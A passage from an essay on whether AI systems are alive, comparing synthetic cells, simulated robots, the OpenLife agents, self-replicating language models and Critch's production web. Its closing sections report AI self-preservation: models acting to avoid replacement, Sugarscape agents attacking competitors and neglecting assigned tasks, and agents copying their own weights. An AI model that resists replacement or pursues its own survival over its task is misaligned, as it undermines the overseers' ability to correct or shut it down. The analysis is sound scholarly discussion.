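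The argument from materials shows that we can't replace the parts of an existing cell with steel, but it doesn't show that a system made of other materials couldn't be organized in the same way. Nor does it rule out an artificial cell made of the usual proteins and lipids. The argument from history implies that the first organism was not an organism, because it had no organism for a parent. Soto and Sonnenschein themselves conclude only that machines with their own agency are unlikely, which is easier to defend.

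### Levin and Haseltine

Some biologists reject the contrast between organisms and machines. Levin, who studies how cells and tissues pursue goals, argues in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that "machine" and "organism" are proposals for how to deal with a thing, rather than rival descriptions of what it really is. A surgeon setting a bone does well to treat the body as a machine, but a psychotherapist does not. Levin also asks what we should say about a being that is half human cells and half circuitry, and why evolution by trial and error should be the only process able to produce minds. His later and much more speculative paper, *Ingressing Minds* (2026), proposes that non-physical patterns, of the same general kind as mathematical truths, shape both living things and machines.

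Levin's examples count against a sharp line, but they don't show that there is no difference between the things on either side of it. A bacterium makes its own enzymes whether we describe it as a mechanism or as a simple mind, while a laptop does not make its own chips. Levin largely agrees that the machines people have built so far are unlike living things, but he expects this to change soon. He therefore rejects the claim about artefacts but not the claim about present AI.

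William Haseltine, a former professor at Harvard Medical School, rejects the claim about present AI, or at least one very like it. In *A New Form Of Life*, Haseltine (2026) defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy, and holds that AI systems have all four. To the objection that they need people to build their hardware and supply their electricity, he replies that every living thing depends on its surroundings, as viruses depend on cells, humans on the Earth and AI on data centres. Walker, in *AI Is Life*, defends the related view that technology is itself life rather than a replacement for it.

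Haseltine's definition of life is reasonable for some purposes, but it requires reproduction, which the self-maintenance criterion does not. Mules would have trouble meeting Haseltine's definition, while viruses meet it easily. A mule does meet the self-maintenance criterion, but a virus does not, because it relies on a cell to make its parts. The comparison between AI and viruses is a good one, and it is a reason to think that AI also fails the criterion.

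The reply about dependence also treats two kinds of dependence as one. A human needs oxygen from the air, but the air doesn't build human lungs. A language model needs electricity from its surroundings, but it also needs people to design it, make its chips, replace the chips that fail and copy its weights to new machines. Closure of constraints allows a system to depend on its surroundings for resources, but not to depend on others to build and maintain it, at least if that dependence extends to everything that makes the system work.

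Haseltine could make a better case by considering a larger system. An AI company sells the use of its models and spends the money on chips, electricity and engineers, who train new models. If the models also write much of the company's software, they help sustain the company that sustains them, much as an enzyme does in a cell. But this would make the company the self-maintaining system and the model one of its parts. For now the company also needs its human employees, who already maintain themselves and do much of the work of maintaining the rest of the company.

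## Artificial systems made to maintain themselves

Researchers have tried to build self-maintaining systems out of chemicals, simulated robots and, most recently, language models. Each system has parts that direct its processes, and we can ask which of these parts it produces or repairs itself.

### Cells built from chemicals

In 1989 the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi and Varela proposed a chemical version of autopoiesis, and Luisi's group in Zürich spent the next decade building examples. In one experiment, an oily compound floating on alkaline water slowly broke down into caprylate, a soap-like molecule. Once enough caprylate had formed, it gathered into tiny clusters called micelles. The micelles took up more of the oil and broke it down much faster, which produced more caprylate and so more micelles. The group later got similar results with vesicles, hollow bubbles whose double-layered wall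 resembles a cell membrane.

These micelles and vesicles make hardly anything besides their own boundary, since the reaction takes place there and regenerates nothing inside it. In 1995, the group put an enzyme that copies RNA into multiplying vesicles. The RNA multiplied too, but nothing made more of the enzyme, so the original supply was spread across more and more vesicles.

Self-maintenance proved harder to achieve than self-reproduction, and the group did not report it until 2001. In its vesicles, one reaction produced a wall molecule while another destroyed it. The vesicles grew when production was faster, decayed when destruction was faster, and held steady when the rates were equal. Nothing in the vesicles adjusted the rates, though, so they could not correct a drift toward decay. Varela had no objection to calling such vesicles alive, but Luisi thought they hardly qualified.

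The most lifelike synthetic cell so far is SpudCell, which Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota announced in July 2026. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) describes how it works. The group filled vesicles with a small genome and a commercial set of 36 enzymes that read DNA and make proteins. A protein in the cell's membrane attracts other vesicles loaded with supplies, which merge with the cell and empty into it. To divide, the cell gathers proteins on its membrane until the crowding bends and splits it.

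SpudCell makes some of what it needs and borrows the rest:

| What SpudCell needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| New copies of its DNA | The cell, following instructions in its genome |
| Proteins for feeding and dividing | The cell, using borrowed ribosomes |
| Membrane lipids | Supply vesicles |
| Ribosomes | *E. coli*, by way of supply vesicles |

The ribosomes seem to matter most. The cells falter after about five rounds of division, perhaps because each division leaves each cell with fewer of the borrowed ribosomes (Youmshajekian, 2026, *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*). Loss of DNA may also contribute, since the genome consists of several separate pieces and only about 30% of the cells still have all of them after five rounds.

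SpudCell contains a small loop in which its DNA directs the production of RNA, and the RNA directs the production of the enzyme that copies the DNA. By Montévil and Mossio's definition, the DNA, RNA and enzyme seem to form a closed set of constraints, because each channels the production of the next and is still intact afterwards. However, the same loop could run in a test tube, and it would stop without ribosomes supplied from outside. Under the definition, a closed set can rely on outside constraints, as gut bacteria rely on the wall of the gut, but the definition doesn't specify how much outside support is allowed.

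*The Triadic Principle of Biology* proposes a stricter test, under which a synthetic cell is not autonomous if its metabolism, boundary or heredity depends for more than several generations on a highly specific input that the cell can't make. Presumably sugar would be acceptable because it is simple and common, but a ribosome would not, because it consists of dozens of proteins and RNA strands that have to assemble in the right order.

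SpudCell grows on ready-made lipids. In *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis*, Restrepo Sierra, Ramirez Gomez and colleagues (2026) built vesicles with six genes, two for copying DNA and four for making a membrane lipid. The amount of DNA increased about tenfold. Of some 34,000 vesicles, about 8% both copied their DNA and made the lipid. But after 16 hours the new lipid was only about 0.7% of the total, too little for the vesicles to grow measurably.

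Most of this work aims at growth and division, but a system could maintain itself without growing or dividing if it replaced its parts as they wore out. *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith II* reports an experiment closer to this kind of self-maintenance, in which a protein-making system in tiny flow reactors regenerated some of its own essential proteins for more than 24 hours. The reactors held the parts together, much as the glass chamber did for the simplified bacterium.

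Chemists can also build systems that are precarious but do little to produce themselves. *DNA affects the phenotype of fuel-dependent coacervate droplets* describes droplets whose building blocks need a chemical fuel to become active and then deactivate by themselves. The droplets grow when fuel is plentiful and dissolve when it runs out. The experimenters supply both the fuel and the building blocks, so the droplets resemble a candle flame more than a cell.

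### Two components that keep each other moving

Evolutionary robotics is a method in which an algorithm tests many simulated robots, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the process. It is awkward for modeling self-production because the programmer has to define in advance what counts as one robot, so the robot doesn't establish its own identity.

Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, tried to avoid this by evolving the components of a system and then checking whether an individual had emerged from their interaction. The system has two identical components that slide along a line, each with a three-node neural network and a single sensor that switches on when the other component is alongside. The evolutionary algorithm favoured pairs that made contact as far as possible from where they started. The components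 face opposite ways, so a fixed rule such as "always move left" would send them in different directions.

The successful pairs found each other and travelled together, swinging back and forth. To test whether each component depended on the other, Froese and Di Paolo restarted a successful run but replaced one component with a recording of its earlier movements. The remaining component soon passed the recording and moved off in the opposite direction. The joint pattern therefore exists only while each component responds to the other, and neither oscillates on its own.

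Each network moves toward one resting state without contact and another during contact. Reaching either would end the pattern, but the components keep moving in and out of contact before that happens. Froese and Di Paolo suggest that self-maintenance in general might involve staying between attractors that would each destroy the system if reached. In the small model of a cell, by contrast, being alive was itself an attractor. A defender of the convergence criterion could answer that the pair as a whole does converge on a pattern of joint movement.

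Froese and Di Paolo concluded that the model did not meet their criteria. The two oscillations depend on each other, as Varela's definition of a closed system requires, but it isn't clear that they form a recognizable unit. The pair has nothing else in its world to interact with, and moving along the line does nothing to keep it together. The pattern also produces very little. The program supplies the components, which can't wear out, so only their oscillation has to be maintained.

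### Habits and internal needs

Habits may also maintain themselves without metabolism. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) compare a habit to a path across a field. People follow the path because the grass there is short, and their walking keeps it short.

In one model, a simulated robot's controller keeps records of the robot's past sensor and motor states and how each was changing. When the robot gets into a similar state again, the records push it to do what it did before. Repetition strengthens these records. Under some conditions, this produces stable patterns that depend on the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings together.

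A later model, *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, treats a habit as a precarious structure of activity that sustains itself. Other work from the University of Auckland argues that some patterns in the original model count as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist.

That may be right about the habits, but it would not make the robot self-maintaining. A habit renews the records that produce it but does not maintain the sensors, motors or computer. In a real robot, a habit of driving in circles could get stronger while it wore out the wheels.

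Researchers have also built agents that maintain something closer to a body. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, which usually depends on success at some task. In the homeostatic version, the reward depends on keeping internal variables, such as energy or temperature, near a set point. Naoto Yoshida and colleagues trained agents this way in work published in 2024.

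A common choice is to square the distance from the set point and reward the agent for reducing the result. Suppose that the set point for energy is 100 and that a meal adds 10:

| Energy before the meal | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same meal is very good for a hungry agent and bad for a full one. Such an agent can learn to look for food before it runs out, which is close to adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense. However, a programmer chose the set point, and the energy variable may play no part in keeping the agent's simulated body or controller working. We could rename the variable "profit" and the agent would learn the same behaviour. The agent therefore has something like adaptivity without any self-production.

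### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious experiment, in which language-model agents ran on the open internet from spring 2026. They had no assigned tasks and were supposed to keep themselves going. There were eventually six, named sami, liv, nyx, uro, me and ne. Two ran on versions of Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on a smaller model installed locally. The published account covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June.

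The language model itself retains nothing from one session to the next. Software wakes the agent at intervals and gives it a set of files, including a description of who it is and a policy for acting. The agent can revise these files, so each session affects how the next one begins. Background processes also organize its experiences into a network of linked statements. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's network had 2,690 items and 10,210 links.

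Each use of the language model costs money, which the system deducts from the agent's budget. Masumori and colleagues call this a metabolism and count an empty budget as death. Early on, the software woke the agent sami every five minutes, including at night. At a few cents each, these wakings used up most of the daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. An agent that slept longer when money was short would be regulating an exchange with its surroundings to keep itself going, which is the closest OpenLife comes to biological agency.

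The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. Around day 79, sami collected its essays into a short book and put it on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first income any agent had earned without being assigned a task.

The agents also needed a lot of practical help from the researchers, who created accounts for them, repaired failures and made technical changes the agents requested. Some of this was necessary because websites use phone checks and other tests to keep programs out. The agents could also be careless. The agent liv received an unsolicited email offering an access key, and ran a command with the key before checking who had sent it. Afterwards the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact and shared warnings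 about scams.

Masumori and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiment, including that they kept changing the system while it ran. In late April they removed a standard instruction against pursuing self-preservation and began describing the agents as artificial life. The agents then sent many more spontaneous messages, defined as those sent when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Some of this apparent spontaneity may therefore have come from the new description. The agents could also find out online that they were part of an artificial-life project. Masumori and colleagues report that the agents were much worse at finding problems they could solve to help themselves persist than at solving problems that people gave them. They do not claim that the system has closure or is autopoietic.

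The budget also makes a poor viability boundary. The researchers chose it, and they gave the agents more money when the agents could no longer cover their expenses. Even if the researchers had enforced the budget, running out of money would not have damaged an agent's files or language model, so more money could have restarted the agent, whereas food can't revive a cell that has starved to death.

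### What an AI agent keeps going

Whether an agent like sami maintains itself depends on much more than its income. The table separates things that the agent uses up from things that last while directing what it does:

| The agent depends on | Does running the agent use it up? | Who provides or maintains it? | Does the agent sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Yes | The researchers | Barely, with one $5 sale |
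| Memory files | No | The agent, using the researchers' software | Largely |
| Model weights | No | The company that trained the model | No |
| Servers | No | The people who run and repair them | No |
| Electricity | Yes | Power companies | No |
| Chips | No | Chip makers | No |

The budget and the electricity are like a cell's food, which the cell must obtain but need not make. The memory files, weights, servers and chips are more like the cell's enzymes and membrane, but the agent maintains only the files. The dependence is also one-way, because the agent needs the weights to rewrite its files, but deleting every file would not change the weights.

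Stronger models have come out since the experiment, and an agent that used one might earn far more. It could then pay people to replace its broken chips. However much it earned, it would sustain its chips only indirectly, because other people would do all the production and repair. One could still call this self-maintenance, since people also maintain themselves by earning money for food, but people turn the food into their own tissue.

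### Language models that train their successors

The weights are the easiest of the missing items for a program to reproduce, because they are only numbers in a file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways to reproduce them. The simplest is for an agent to copy the file, as some agents have already done in other researchers' tests. Hintze is mainly interested in whether language models could evolve, and exact copies give natural selection no variation to act on. Exact copying does help with self-maintenance, because a backup protects the weights if one computer fails. But the copy still needs another computer, which the agent didn't make.

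Hintze also built tiny language models that train their own successors. Each model produces a text, its "genome", which is both a program and training data. An environment called "the box" runs the program, which trains a new model to produce the same text. The new model's text then trains another model, and so on. In a test over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 texts were exact copies. The others had errors, all of which stopped the program from producing a working successor. To find out whether errors could be inherited, Hintze added lines to the genome that the computer copies but never runs. A harmless error in one of these lines reappeared in the next two generations.

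In another experiment, 100 of these models competed for computing power. The starting design made exact copies of itself about 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations of selection, the rate had risen to 92%, mostly because of two chance errors that improved how the models trained.

The genome directs the training that makes the weights, and the weights direct the production of the next genome. This is arguably a closed set of constraints, much like SpudCell's loop of DNA, RNA and copying enzyme. It also depends on outside support as heavily as SpudCell's loop does, because the box runs the programs and reads out the texts on computers that people maintain. Hintze compares the box to the cell that a virus infects. The comparison seems right, and it means these models fail the self-maintenance criterion for the same reason a virus does.

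The models also replace themselves, but no individual model does anything to stay in working order. As with the salmon, the pattern persists through the lineage rather than in any individual.

Training a successor is much less practical for a useful language model. Hintze used a small model with 0.6 billion parameters to generate text, then trained a new model of the same design on that text. The training covered two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and took about two days on a powerful graphics processor. The new model reproduced the genome well, but on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning it recovered only about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, so this would be a poor way for a capable model to preserve its knowledge.

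### Firms that supply one another

No single agent is likely to make its own servers, electricity and chips, but a group of automated companies might. In a scenario the AI researcher Andrew Critch described in 2021, companies hand over more and more of their management to AI because automated companies make decisions and deals faster. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing start trading with one another. Eventually they form what Critch calls a production web, which can keep operating without anything from outside companies.

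Suppose that one company in the web makes chips for the computers that control a robot factory, and that the factory's robots repair the chip plant. If an arrow again means "channels the production or repair of", the dependences are:

chip plant → computers → robots → chip plant.

Together the companies form a closed set of constraints, even though none of them maintains itself alone. In today's economy, people do much of the repairing and directing, so the loop depends on human workers. In Critch's story, these workers are removed one step at a time, and no company has to intend the final result.

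The web would meet the physical version of the self-maintenance criterion much better than any present AI system, but it might not be an agent. If chips became scarce, their price would rise and the chip company would make more of them. Bich and colleagues would probably call this dynamic stability rather than regulation, because no separate part of the web would monitor the whole. A shared planning system that detected a threat to the web and redirected the companies would be such a part. The web could be dangerous even without such a system, because in Critch's story the companies gradually use up resources that people need to live.

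### Self-preservation as a means to an end

A system with none of this organization can also try hard to stay in existence. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to sell a shop's old stock by Friday. If the agent stops running on Wednesday, the stock may not sell, so the agent has a reason to keep running. Almost any task gives an agent a similar reason. In laboratory tests, some language models have acted to avoid being replaced.

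This kind of self-preservation is a means to completing a task, and it doesn't require the agent to make its own parts. It should also disappear when it no longer helps with the task. If another agent could sell the stock just as well, the original agent would have no reason to resist being replaced, and a guided missile succeeds only by destroying itself. A bacterium's self-maintenance isn't a means to something else in this way, because a bacterium that stopped producing its enzymes and membrane would soon cease to exist and so could not have a task.

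Some behaviour fits neither description well. In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami reported on language-model agents in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a model in which agents have to gather a limited resource. When the resource was scarce, some agents put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and attacked competitors. Since they were neglecting those tasks, they can't have been preserving themselves in order to complete them. They may have been imitating people, since language models learn from human writing, which often describes people trying to survive.

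Masumori and colleagues suggest that language models may already have a latent disposition toward self-maintenance but lack a place to act on it. OpenLife gave its agents such a place, and they still relied on an allowance. Even if the agents had wanted to survive as much as any animal does, the table of what they sustain would be the same, because wanting to survive would not have enabled them to make chips or train weights.

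Conversely, the companies in Critch's story could keep one another going even though none of them aimed to preserve the web. This affects how people could stop such systems. Giving an AI agent a different task might remove its reason to resist a shutdown, but stopping the web would mean breaking enough of the dependencies between the companies that they could no longer repair one another.
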